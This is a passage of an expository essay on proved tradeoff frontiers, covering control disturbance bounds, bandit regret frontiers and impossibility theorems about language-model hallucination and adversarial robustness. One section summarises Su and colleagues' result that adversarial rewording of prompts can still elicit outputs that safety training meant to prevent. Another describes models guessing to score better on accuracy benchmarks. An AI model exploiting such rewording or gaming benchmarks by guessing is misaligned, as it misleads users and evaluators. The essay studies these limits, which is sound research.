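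Fang and Zhu also give a looser version of the limit for the largest possible error. If each push is spread evenly between −1 and 1 cm, their floor for the cart is 2 cm, but no controller can guarantee less than 3 cm. Let M be the largest displacement that occurs. It is at least 1 cm, because the newest push can add 1 cm in either direction. At displacement M the command must be −(M + 1) or stronger, because otherwise a push of +1 would carry the cart beyond M. If the push is −1 instead, the command and push add up to at least M + 2 in size, which is at least 3 cm. The controller u = −2x achieves exactly 3 cm. The 2 cm floor is therefore correct but is not a usable design target.

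### Where the floor disappears

The floor depends on how unpredictable the next disturbance is, given the earlier ones. Suppose the pushes are normal with standard deviation s. The floor for a stable plant is s if they are independent, 0.44s if successive pushes have a correlation of 0.9, and 0.14s if the correlation is 0.99. A perfectly predictable disturbance, such as a steady slope or a sine wave of known frequency, has a conditional entropy of minus infinity. Since 2 to that power is zero, the bound is then only that the error is at least zero, which is always true. Learning can remove the error from a predictable disturbance, as it did for the cart on an unknown slope.

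A limit can still hold when the bound is empty. Fang and Zhu assume that the disturbance has a probability density. If a coin toss decides whether a push is 1 cm to the left or right, the push has no density, so its differential entropy is also minus infinity, although nobody can predict it. The algebra for the cart used only the mean, variance and independence of the pushes, so the floor of 2s still holds for coin tosses. A bound for discrete disturbances needs an argument of that kind or a different measure of unpredictability.

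Fang and Zhu also state their bound for disturbances whose statistics change over time, but then the part for unstable plants can fail. Their proof assumes that the information the error carries at one step is at least the average over all steps. Suppose the hilltop cart is almost undisturbed except for rare kicks of standard deviation s, with longer and longer gaps between them. Their formula uses the entropy of the kicks and gives a bound of 2s. Under the controller u = −1.5x, however, the total push is about s at a kick, 1.5s one step later, and 0.75s after that, so it never gets near 2s. That step of the proof is sound for disturbances with steady statistics, because a sequence cannot stay below its own long-run average.

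The disturbance must also be independent of whatever the policy contains when it starts. A policy trained in a simulator that replays the same random pushes could memorise them and do better than the bound in that simulator. An engineer who sees a trained policy do this should therefore check the random seeds before doubting the theorem.

### Regret against each action separately

Fang and Zhu's theorem gives a lower bound on one quantity. Bandit theory provides a proved tradeoff frontier between several quantities that holds for every policy. In a bandit problem, an agent chooses one of K actions in each of n rounds and sees a noisy reward for that action only. In *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, Lattimore (2015) studies what happens when a designer favours some actions. For example, a company that tries new strategies might want an especially small loss if its existing strategy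 turns out to be the best.

He therefore measures regret against each action separately. Let Bᵢ be the most that the policy can lose on average over the n rounds, compared with always taking action i, in any environment where the mean rewards lie within 1 of one another. The noise is normal with standard deviation 1. Up to constant factors, the achievable sets of worst-case regrets are exactly those in which every action i satisfies

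Bᵢ ≥ the smaller of n and Σ n/Bⱼ, with the sum over all the other actions j.

With two actions, this reduces to B₁ × B₂ ≥ n, unless one of the regrets is at least n. For n = 10,000, a policy can have regrets of 100 and 100, 10 and 1,000, or 1 and 10,000. The last pair guarantees nothing for the second action, because no policy can lose more than 10,000.

The two-action case closely fits the form of Bode's law. The class contains every policy, the index runs over the two actions, and the quantity is the logarithm of the worst-case regret for each action. The two logarithms sum to at least ln n, up to a constant that does not grow with n.

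### Why a neglected action costs so much

Suppose a policy's total reward over 10,000 rounds must be no more than about 1,000 below that of always taking action 2. Consider two environments in which action 1 gives an average reward of 0.5. Action 2 gives an average of 0.4 in the bad environment and 0.6 in the good one. In the good environment, a policy that stays with action 1 loses 0.1 per round, or 1,000 in total. To do better, it has to find out that action 2 is good, which it can do only by taking action 2.

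The average of 100 rewards has a standard error of 0.1, so about 100 tries are enough to separate 0.4 from 0.6. In the bad environment, each try loses 0.1, for a regret of 10 against action 1. If the designer wants a regret of at most 100 against action 2, the policy has to detect a much smaller advantage of 0.01. That takes about 10,000 tries, which lose a total of 100 in the matching bad environment. In general, detecting an advantage of ε takes about 1/ε² tries and loses about 1/ε. Since ε is B₂/n, the loss against action 1 is about n/B₂.

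Lattimore makes this exact by comparing the policy's behaviour in the two environments:

1. He sets ε = 4B₂/n. In the good environment the policy must then take action 2 in at least three quarters of the rounds, since otherwise its regret against action 2 would exceed B₂.
2. In the bad environment, by the same reasoning, it may take action 2 in at most a quarter of the rounds. (He numbers the actions so that action 1 has the smallest regret.)
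3. The rewards differ between the environments only in rounds where the policy takes action 2. If it does so T₂ times on average in the bad environment, a standard inequality shows that its average use of action 2 can differ between the two environments by at most n·ε·√T₂ rounds.
4. The difference has to be at least n/2, so √T₂ is at least 1/(2ε), and T₂ is at least 1/(4ε²).
5. Each of these tries loses ε in the bad environment, so B₁ is at least 1/(4ε) = n/(16B₂).

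(Lattimore prints n/(8B₂), but omits a square in the fourth step.) The argument covers any policy because it uses only the fact that identical data lead to identical choices.

The frontier contains a sum because the policy must try each additional action separately, and the losses from those tries add up. With eleven actions and 10,000 rounds, treating all actions alike gives a regret of about 316 against each. Lowering the regret against one action to 100 raises it to 1,000 against each of the other ten. Lowering it to 10 raises the others to 10,000, so the policy guarantees nothing for any action except that one.

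### The algorithm that matches the frontier

Lattimore's algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, takes the action with the highest score in each round. An action's score is

average reward so far + √((4/T)·ln(N/T)) − 1/√N,

where T counts how often the policy has tried the action, N = (n/B)², and the middle term is zero once T exceeds N. The middle term is a bonus that keeps the policy trying actions it knows little about. The last term is a handicap equal to B/n, the regret that the designer allows per round.

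For target regrets of 10 and 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, action 1 has a handicap of 0.001 and a bonus that never runs out. Action 2 has a handicap of 0.1 and loses its bonus after 100 tries, the same number as in the proof. If action 2 is better by less than 0.1, the policy may abandon it permanently, but this adds less than 1,000 regret over the whole run. If action 2 is better by clearly more than 0.1, the policy will usually detect this in the first tries.

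Each regret is guaranteed to be at most 252 times its target. For 10,000 rounds and targets of 100, this bound is 25,200, which is more than the largest possible loss. If both targets are the square root of the number of rounds, the bound becomes informative only above about 63,500 rounds. The argument above shows that the product of the two regrets is at least n/16, which is 625 for 10,000 rounds, not 10,000. The theorem therefore establishes how the regrets trade off as n grows, but the pairs 100 and 100 or 10 and 1,000 are right only up to these constants.

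Lattimore's simulations suggest that the algorithm does much better than a factor of 252. With two actions, 5,000 rounds and targets of 17 and 292, it clearly beat the standard algorithm MOSS when the favoured action was best and clearly lost to it when the other action was best. He did not tune the constants because he expected this to make the proof much longer with no practical benefit.

The frontier also depends on noise, as he notes. Without noise in the rewards, trying each action once would show which is best, and with two actions the regret would never exceed 1. The frontier remains even in a fixed environment, because it concerns the losses a learner takes before reaching the best long-run average, which it can still do there.

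### When the agent sees every reward

In the experts setting, the agent sees after each round the reward that every action would have given, just as an investor who holds one stock can still see the prices of the others. An expert here is any source of advice the agent could have followed. The agent no longer has to give up reward to test action 2, because it can see that action's reward while taking action 1.

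In *The Pareto Regret Frontier*, Koolen derived the exact frontier for two experts whose losses lie between 0 and 1. The formula for long runs gives the following regrets over 10,000 rounds. The last column shows the bandit frontier without its constants, which is n divided by the favoured regret, capped at the largest possible loss.

| Regret against the favoured action | Regret against the other, all rewards visible | Regret against the other, bandit |
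|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 250 |
| 8.3 | 108 | 1,200 |
| 0.85 | 201 | 10,000 |
| 0.04 | 300 | 10,000 |

The noise differs between the two settings, so only the growth of the last two columns can be compared. In the experts setting, cutting the favoured regret a thousandfold, from 40 to 0.04, raises the other regret less than eightfold. In the bandit, cutting the favoured regret twelvefold raises the other regret twelvefold.

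This is because an agent that learns about other actions without taking them can demand very strong evidence before it switches from the one it favours. Making a false alarm a thousand times less likely requires only a few times as much data, since the evidence needed grows with the logarithm of the inverse error rate. In a bandit, the agent can get that data only by taking the action it suspects is worse.

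There is still a tradeoff. Koolen proves that, with two experts, an agent can have exactly zero regret against one only by always following it, which can lead to a regret of n against the other. But allowing a tiny regret avoids most of this loss. *Competitive ratio versus regret minimization* (2019) reports that, with N experts, an earlier algorithm achieved an exponentially small regret against one of them and kept the usual bound of order √(n log N) for the rest.

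Whether Lattimore's frontier applies to a given agent therefore depends largely on what the agent observes. An agent that can replay a logged case with each of its tools and compare the results has full feedback on that case. An agent that sends a customer one of two possible replies sees only the customer's reaction to that reply.

### A frontier that only covered the usual algorithms

In the experts setting, Even-Dar, Kearns and colleagues (2008) found a frontier that looked like Lattimore's but held for a much smaller class of algorithms. Their paper, *Regret to the best vs. regret to the average*, compared an agent with the best expert and with the average of all experts. Suppose one expert earns 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, while the other earns 0, 1, 0, 1. The best expert, the worst and the average all end with the same total. A standard algorithm still falls behind them by something of order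 √T over T rounds, because after each round it moves a little weight, of order 1/√T, to the expert that has just won, and this expert loses the next round.

They proved that for a wide class of algorithms, the regret against the best expert times the regret against the average is at least of order T. The class contains every algorithm whose weights, when there are two experts and all gains are 0 or 1, depend only on how far one expert is ahead. It includes the best-known algorithms, and one of them, Exponential Weights, can reach any point on the frontier with a suitable learning rate.

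A simple rule breaks the product, although someone who tested only these algorithms would have seen it hold every time. Suppose that a standard algorithm has a regret of at most 100 over the run. The agent splits its weight evenly between two experts until one is 200 ahead, which puts the agent 100 ahead of the worse expert. It then starts the standard algorithm, which trails whichever expert does better from then on by at most 100. The agent's regret is therefore at most 200 against the best expert and at most zero against the worst. The proof had also covered regret against the worst expert, with the same product.

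The rule falls outside the class because its weights depend on whether the lead has ever reached 200, not only on the current lead. With a more elaborate version, which becomes more aggressive in phases, Even-Dar and colleagues achieve constant regret against the average and regret of order √T·log T against the best of a fixed number of experts. They also prove that any algorithm with regret of order √T against the best must have regret of at least order √T against the average. The limit for all policies is thus an extra logarithmic factor in the regret against the best, which is far weaker than the product that holds for the usual algorithms.

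### Betting on causal structure

In Lattimore's frontier the designer favours an action, but a designer can also favour a type of environment. Suppose a doctor chooses among 100 drugs, and each drug affects recovery only through the patient's blood pressure, which falls into one of four categories after treatment. If the doctor already knows how often each drug leads to each category, only the recovery rate in each category is unknown, and learning these four rates is much quicker than testing 100 drugs separately. But the doctor does not know whether some drugs also affect recovery in other ways.

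Liu, Attias and Roy (2024), in *Causal Bandits*, call an environment conditionally benign if the reward, given what the agent observes after acting, does not depend on the action. For A actions, Z categories and T rounds, the best possible worst-case regret is of order √(ZT) in benign environments and √(AT) in general. Let R₁ be an algorithm's worst regret over benign environments and R₂ its worst over all environments. They prove that, for some constant c,

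R₁ × R₂ ≥ c·A·T,

unless R₂ grows in proportion to T, which means that the algorithm may never learn at all.

For the 100 drugs, four categories and a million patients, leaving out constants and logarithms, an algorithm that ignores blood pressure has a regret of 10,000 everywhere. One that exploits it fully can reach 2,000 in benign environments, but its worst-case regret is then at least 50,000. An intermediate algorithm could have a regret of 5,000 in benign environments and 20,000 in the worst case.

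Dynamic balancing reaches every such point up to logarithmic factors. It runs two learners side by side, one that uses the causal structure and one that ignores it, each with a claimed bound on its regret. In each round, it picks the learner whose claimed regret so far, multiplied by a weight the designer sets, is smaller. It suspends a learner that earns less than its claimed bound allows. The weights determine which point on the frontier the method reaches.

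A doctor who knew for certain that the environment was benign could avoid the conflict by using the faster learner. But the faster learner also needs information on how often each action leads to each category. Liu and colleagues prove that without any such information, an algorithm's regret in some benign environment is of order √(AT), which is 10,000 in the example, so it gains nothing from the structure. Approximate frequencies are enough if their errors are of order 1/√T, or about one in a thousand here.

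### Low regret and steady choices

Another frontier for bandits involves how much an agent's choices vary from run to run. Chen and Lu (2026), in *Bandit Allocational Instability*, simulated Thompson sampling, an algorithm that takes each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the data so far. For 5,000 rounds, the algorithm chose between two identical actions, each of which gave a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability. Across 20,000 runs, the number of times it took the first action covered almost the whole range from 0 to 5,000. If a video platform used this algorithm to distribute viewers among creators, two equally good creators could end up with audiences of very different sizes by chance.

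In the bandit proof, a policy's variability is the standard deviation of the number of times it takes an action, for whichever action varies most. The theorem is that, over T rounds, worst-case regret times worst-case variability is at least of order T^(3/2). For 10,000 rounds, the product is of order one million. A policy with a regret of about 100 therefore has a variability of order 10,000, the largest order possible, while a policy with a regret of 1,000 can have a variability of about 1,000.

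The reason resembles Lattimore's. To keep regret low, a policy has to abandon a slightly worse action quickly. The data it has don't distinguish such an action from an equally good one, so it will also abandon equally good actions, and which ones it abandons depends on chance. Chen and Lu give an algorithm with tunable exploration that matches the frontier up to logarithmic factors.

The theorem covers only policies whose worst-case regret grows more slowly than T. A policy that takes the actions in strict rotation has no variability, and its regret can grow in proportion to T because it never learns.

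## Read the theorems about language models: what each one fixes

The bounds for feedback loops and bandits depend on something that no policy can observe. Most well-known impossibility theorems about language models similarly depend on what the learner cannot observe, such as errors that never appear in the training text, or on facts that the text mentions only once. In these theorems, the controller is usually the learning algorithm, and the plant includes the text it learns from. Each theorem holds something fixed that a designer may be able to change.

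### Valid output and breadth

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) studies a learner that sees random examples from an unknown language K and must then produce new ones. A language here is a set of strings. K contains every correct string, so any string outside it is a hallucination. The learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages and knows that K is on it. It never sees an example of an error.

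The learner is consistent if the probability that it can produce anything outside K approaches zero as it sees more examples. It has breadth if the probability that it can produce every unseen string in K approaches one.

Suppose the strings are whole numbers. One candidate language contains all of them. Each of the others contains every even number, but odd numbers only up to some limit. For example, the candidate with limit 5 contains the even numbers and 1, 3 and 5. A learner that produces only even numbers is always right but lacks breadth. Producing every number gives the learner breadth, but leads to errors if the true language has a limit.

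No learner can achieve both. Suppose one could, and we show it even numbers and the number 1. Since it succeeds when the limit is 1, it must eventually stop producing odd numbers above 1. We then show it 3 and continue with even numbers until it stops producing odd numbers above 3, then do the same with 5, and so on. In the long run it sees every whole number, so its examples fit the language without a limit. But it keeps returning to a state in which it rules out nearly all odd numbers, so it never settles on the right language.

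In this argument an opponent chooses the order of the examples, but Kalavasis and colleagues prove the same result for random examples. Their theorem covers every list of candidates that is not identifiable, meaning that no learner can always work out which candidate is right from valid examples alone. Classical results of Gold and Angluin show that most interesting infinite lists are not identifiable.

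The proof shows that a successful generator could be used to identify K. If a learner had both consistency and breadth, its possible outputs and the examples it had seen would together make up exactly K. One could then compare each candidate in order with this set on the first n strings and pick the first that agrees. As n grows, every wrong candidate listed before K eventually disagrees with the set, so this procedure would find K. No procedure can do this for such a list, so no learner can have both properties.

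The comparison requires checking whether the generator can produce a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues show that this is possible for any model that writes one token at a time using a finite computation per token, even if it calls other programs such as a code interpreter. Later work by Charikar and Pabbaraju, among others, removed this requirement for lists that fail a closely related condition.

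A model fails the theorem's consistency test if it can produce any invalid string, however rarely. A typical language model gives every token some positive probability, so it can produce every string and fails even if its errors have a total probability of one in a billion. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that one ideal point is impossible to reach, but they leave open how much of the language a generator must miss if it may hallucinate at a given rate, so they have not established a frontier. They also show that a learner whose set of outputs eventually stops changing can't meet the slightly weaker goal of avoiding all errors while missing only finitely many strings.

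Negative examples remove the tradeoff between consistency and breadth. In the number example, a learner that also sees some numbers marked as invalid can assume there is no limit until an odd number is marked, then set the limit just below the smallest such number. If the limit is 5, the learner is right once it sees 7 marked as invalid. If there is no limit, it is right from the start. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that with both kinds of example, consistency and breadth are possible together for every countable list, and the probability of failure shrinks exponentially. They see this as a reason to use human feedback after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

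The learner can also succeed if the list of possible languages is finite. If the largest possible limit in the example were a million, the learner could always choose the smallest language that contains everything it had seen and would eventually be right.

### Facts that appear once

The theorem above gives no error rate, but Kalai and Vempala (2023) derive one in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for facts that follow no pattern, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. They assume that the training text contains no errors and that each document states at most one such fact.

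Their condition on the model is calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated in their sense if the statements it produces with a given probability have, on average, that same probability in real text. Miscalibration measures how far a model departs from this, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose 20% of the facts in the training text appear exactly once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the next document then has roughly a 20% chance of stating a fact the text has not mentioned. So the facts the model has seen make up about 80% of future text. These facts can take up no more than that share of a calibrated model's output, so about 20% of its output must be statements it has not seen. The model can't distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, and far more of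 them are false, so nearly all of this 20% is false.

With n training documents, and if all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ (share of facts seen once) − miscalibration − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of all posts about meals state a fact that appears only once. With a million posts and 100,000 false statements for every true one, the last two terms of their bound are 0.003 and 0.007, so a perfectly calibrated model would hallucinate in at least 49% of its statements about meals.

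The inequality has the form of a proved frontier: for every training algorithm, the hallucination rate and the miscalibration add up to at least about the share of facts seen once. When that share is 20%, a calibrated model at one end of the frontier has a hallucination rate of about 20%. A model at the other end answers "I don't know" wherever it would otherwise invent a fact. It never hallucinates, but its miscalibration is about 20% because it admits ignorance far more often than real text does.

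Calibration is valuable in a phone keyboard that suggests the next word, but it is of little use to someone who asks a chatbot for a fact. A chatbot's designer therefore loses little by giving up calibration to reduce hallucination. Kalai and Vempala say that their result does not make hallucination inevitable, and they expect training after pretraining to reduce it while making the model less calibrated. They also find no statistical reason for models to hallucinate facts that the training text repeats, such as the titles of published articles, or facts that follow rules, such as arithmetic.

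For some facts, such as birthdays, the bound gives no information. Each right birthday has 364 wrong ones, so the third term alone is at least 300/364, or 0.82. *Innovation* (2026) examines a version of the bound that assumes less about how likely each fact is. That version's error term grows with the training set, so with 10,000 facts and a billion unseen statements, it gives no information once there are more than about 100,000 documents.

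The bound also predicts a particular model's error rate poorly. Miao and Kearns, in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), considered treating it as an equation, but the weights of its terms varied widely with the model and the data, so they kept only the qualitative relationship.

### Why trained models still guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to models that receive prompts and can say "I don't know". They build a test in which half of the items are valid answers, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors picked at random. The language model takes the test by labelling an item valid if it gives that item a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid answers, then for every model

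error rate ≥ 2 × (share of test items mislabelled) − V/E − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the model's total probability for the items it labels valid and their total probability in real text.

The proof is short. If the model mislabels m errors as valid, it gives each a probability above 1/E, so it produces errors with probability above m/E. If it mislabels some valid answers as errors, it gives each at most 1/E, and all of them together at most V/E. These answers may be much more probable in real text. Apart from δ, the model must have given the difference to errors it labelled correctly, so it will produce those errors too.

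The inequality holds for every model, but the error floor is high only when δ is small. For example, a model that always says "I don't know" has a large δ and makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is small after ordinary pretraining. Multiplying all the probabilities above the threshold by a common factor, then rescaling the total to 1, changes the training loss at a rate of δ, so a model at a minimum of the loss has δ = 0.

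This version gives a much tighter bound for birthdays. With 100 million training examples, 20% of which state a birthday that appears only once, a model with δ = 0 has an error rate of at least 18.0%, and an efficient algorithm achieves 20.1%. With a million examples, the lower bound falls to 7.7%.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining. A program that looks up answers in a database, uses a calculator for sums and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also explains that hallucinations are not inevitable because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

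They blame the way most tests score answers for the guessing that remains. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others. If it guesses, it gets 64 right and 36 wrong on average. If it abstains, it gets 60 right and none wrong. A test that counts only right answers favours guessing by four points. If each wrong answer also costs a point, guessing scores 28 and abstaining 60. In general, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes a guess worthwhile only if it is right with a probability above t, so a threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

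One proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in each question. Without it, a model has to adopt one level of caution for everybody, and no level is best for all users. The email assistant has the same problem, because people with different stakes send it the same text. If the question states the penalty, the tradeoff disappears, because the model does best at every penalty by answering only when its confidence is above the threshold that the penalty sets.

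*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple way to reduce errors on four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. All four models made fewer errors but also gave fewer right answers, so a ranking by accuracy would penalise any developer who adopted the method. The test covered only this method, so it does not show that every way of reducing errors must also reduce right answers.

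Scores from autumn 2026 show how much models differ in this respect. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of 3,000 factual questions. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it declined or answered in part. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest of any model on the benchmark, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

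The rate by itself can mislead, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. The benchmark also has a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and its rate of 11% imply that about 59% of its answers were right and 5% wrong. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a net score of 46, which implies that 22% of its answers were wrong. That is about two thirds of the questions it did not get right, roughly six times Gemini 4 Carbon's rate. Claude Fable 5.1 scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one, and Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher otherwise.

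These models have all had further training, so Kalai and Vempala's floor for calibrated models does not fully apply to them. The wide range of rates suggests that guessing depends largely on what developers reward. Developers now have some reason to reward abstention. In Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this benchmark counts for 10% of the firm's main index and avoiding hallucination for another 5%. With these weights, if a model fails 40% of the questions and never guesses, a first guess raises its index score only if the chance of being right is above about 56%.

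### Accounts that do not balance

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, looks for a limit in how a model's parts combine what they know. He lists four properties of an ideal answer: the parts report their knowledge truthfully, the answer shows no more confidence than they supplied, every relevant part contributes, and the answer is the best the available knowledge allows. He proves in three settings that these properties can conflict. In the latest revision, he writes that each theorem has "a switch that turns the trade-off on".

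In the first setting, the parts bid to influence the answer, as in an auction. The proof uses the Green–Laffont theorem from economics. Suppose neighbours must decide whether to buy a streetlight, and each reports what it is worth to them. No system of payments can always make honest reporting each neighbour's best choice, lead to the right decision and add up to zero. In the language-model setting, the impossibility depends on a fact that all the parts hold and compete to assert. Without such a fact, the payments can balance.

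In the second setting, the parts give probabilities, and a loss function scores them. Suppose one part gives the next token a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.9. With the usual logarithmic loss, their losses are 0.69 and 0.11, which average 0.40. Their average forecast, 0.7, has a loss of only 0.36. Karpowicz treats such a gap as confidence that the parts did not supply. The gap arises from disagreement between the parts, and is zero if both give 0.7.

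The third setting is the transformer, the usual architecture of language models, in which each part adds a score to every possible token. Karpowicz compares the sum of the parts' separate losses with the loss of the whole model. The gap is positive for every way of dividing the model into parts, so this theorem needs no switch. But you can infer little about the answer from the gap. For example, counting a part that adds zero to the score of each of 50,000 tokens raises the gap by ln 50,000, or about 10.8, without changing the output. Karpowicz acknowledges that the gap depends on how one divides the model, and that a switch reappears under a different accounting rule.

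He also states that the theorems do not prove that any answer is false. A correct answer can still have excess confidence in his sense, so the result is much weaker than the paper's title suggests. In his example, a user asks how talks between two countries ended, and the model has information that the talks took place but not about their outcome. It could answer with exactly that. He objects that the user may find this answer unsatisfying, but many designers would accept that drawback.

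Karpowicz does usefully distinguish truth from support. If someone supplies the evidence, a program can sometimes check that an answer does not go beyond it. That answer can still be false if the evidence is wrong, and a correct answer can lack support.

### Unwanted outputs that stay possible

Another group of theorems gives lower bounds on the chance that some prompt will elicit behaviour that training was meant to prevent. In *Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024), the conclusion is that no safety training can rule this out. It depends on two assumptions:

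- The subject of a prompt determines which outputs are possible, and the wording changes only their probabilities.
- Safety training does not remove the unwanted outputs from the set of possible ones. Nor does it make the model give the same reply to every request.

Under these assumptions, each prompt corresponds to a point in a space of probability distributions over a fixed set of outputs. In one region, the total probability of the unwanted outputs is below some threshold, and in the other it is at or above that threshold. Safety training is meant to move points into the first region, and an adversary rewords a prompt to move its point into the second. The proof adapts work on image classifiers that bounds the size of the region from which an adversary cannot succeed.

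The second assumption matters because multiplying an output's odds can make it likely only if its probability is above zero. For example, a change that multiplies the odds by 1,000 raises a probability of 0.1% to about 50%. Su and colleagues support the assumption with experiments in which researchers still obtained unwanted outputs from trained models.

The weakest form of the assumption is almost always true, since a typical model gives every string some positive probability. But this form is not very informative, because that probability may be far too small for any wording to raise it enough. In practice, it matters more how far a permitted change of wording can move the probabilities. Testers can measure this, and it can differ between models.

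An earlier theorem in the same paper, about pretraining, also has a condition that a developer can affect. It bounds how far a pretrained model's output on harmful subjects can differ from the distribution that produced its training text. The bound is the sum of the model's overall training error and a statistical term, divided by the share α of prompts on harmful subjects. If the sum is 0.05 and α is 20%, the bound is 0.25, so the model must imitate the harmful text fairly closely. If α is 1%, the bound is 5, which imposes no limit because the distance can't exceed 1.

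A developer can therefore avoid the conclusion by keeping the material out of the training text or by finding a training method that really removes the outputs. The theorem covers only the model's own outputs. If the harness checks each output before releasing it, the controller is the model and the check together, and a claim about that system needs a new proof. Su and colleagues also propose a change to safety training, and report that it improved safety on two benchmarks without lowering the model's general helpfulness score.

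### Which learners and agents the theorems cover

| Theorem | Covers | Holds fixed | What removes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Every learner that writes token by token | Only valid examples, and a list of candidates that they cannot settle | Examples of errors, or a finite list |
| Kalai and Vempala, extended by Kalai and colleagues | Every training algorithm, with the full floor only for calibrated models | Facts without a pattern, and training to predict text | Abstaining, or looking the fact up |
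| Karpowicz | Models divided into parts under a stated accounting rule | The accounting rule | No contested facts, agreement among the parts, or another rule |
| Su and colleagues | Models that can still produce the unwanted output | The set of possible outputs | Data or training that removes the output |

Only the theorems in the first two rows quantify over learning algorithms, as Lattimore's frontier does over policies. The other two concern a kind of model, so anyone applying them to a particular system must first show that the system is of that kind.

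Kalai and Vempala's theorem best meets the checklist's other items. It sets a floor on the hallucination rate plus miscalibration. One can estimate this floor by counting facts in the training text, and some models come close to it. Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem gives no numerical floor. Karpowicz's floor depends on how one divides the model, so it does not follow from the plant alone.

None of the theorems gives a floor for an agent that acts, observes the result and acts again. Kalavasis and colleagues' learner gets no feedback on whether its output was valid. A coding agent gets that feedback when a program fails to compile, and each such failure is a negative example of the kind that removes their limit. Su and colleagues consider one response to one prompt and do not model the permissions that determine what an agent can do with its output.

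Kalai and Vempala's floor applies to a model that must answer from its training text alone. Suppose such a model would invent 20% of the birthdays it states, and an agent built on it can consult a registry that lists nine tenths of the people concerned. The agent then has to guess or abstain on only 2% of the birthdays. The remaining tradeoff is between errors, abstentions and lookups, much like the email assistant's choice between mistakes and questions to its owner.

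## Check the assumptions against data: accuracy and robustness in image classifiers

A theorem about a constructed example applies to a real system only if the system meets the theorem's assumptions. Researchers have measured whether these assumptions hold for image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as "horse" or "ship".

Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right when an adversary may alter each image slightly, usually by changing every pixel by up to ε on a scale from 0 to 1. A common choice is ε = 8/255, or about 0.031. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports that an ordinary network got 93.8% of CIFAR-10's small photographs right, and none after an attack of this size. Adversarial training, which trains the network on images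 already altered by an adversary, raised robust accuracy to 43.5% but lowered ordinary accuracy to 83.5%. Many teams have seen the same pattern, and some have concluded that greater robustness must lower ordinary accuracy.

### A theorem about one distribution

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved this for constructed data structured like Tramèr and Boneh's example with two types of attack. One strong feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability p, and many weak, normally distributed features predict the label reliably only when summed.

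With the numbers from that example, the strong feature is right 95% of the time and the sum of the 10,000 weak features is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier therefore has to use the weak features to be more than 95% accurate.

An adversary who can change every feature by up to 0.06 can again make the weak features of a +1 example look exactly like those of a −1 example, while the strong feature hardly changes. By the theorem, any classifier with an ordinary error rate of δ has robust accuracy of at most δ·p/(1 − p), which is 19δ for p = 0.95.

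The proof compares two situations that look the same to the classifier. In both, the strong feature is +1 and the weak features come from the −1 distribution. In ordinary data, this happens when the label is −1 and the strong feature is wrong, which is the case for 5% of −1 examples. Under attack, it happens for 95% of +1 examples. Answering +1 is wrong in the first situation and right in the second. Each point of ordinary error therefore allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy, the ratio of 95% to 5%. Errors on examples whose features all agree allow far less.

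| Ordinary accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 99% | 19% |
| 98% | 38% |
| 96% | 76% |
| 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature achieves the accuracies in the last row. The frontier in the table is proved for every classifier, regardless of its architecture or amount of training data. The loss is modest in this example, though, since giving up about 5 points of ordinary accuracy raises robust accuracy from almost nothing to 95%.

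### Measuring the distance between classes

Yang and colleagues asked whether this is true of real images. For each image in four datasets, they found the nearest training image with a different label, measuring distance as the largest difference in any pixel.

| Dataset | Usual attack size ε | Distance needed (2ε) | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
|---|---|---|---|
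| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 |

For the last two datasets, they left out a few images that were very noisy or appeared twice with different labels. *OCCAM* (2024) reports that images of different classes are also typically well separated in Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes.

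Whenever the classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy and 100% robust accuracy exists. One such classifier assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest image. Suppose the classes are at least 0.212 apart and an adversary moves a picture of a horse by 0.031. The altered picture is at most 0.031 from the horses and at least 0.181 from everything else, so the classifier still labels it "horse".

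### Why both theorems hold

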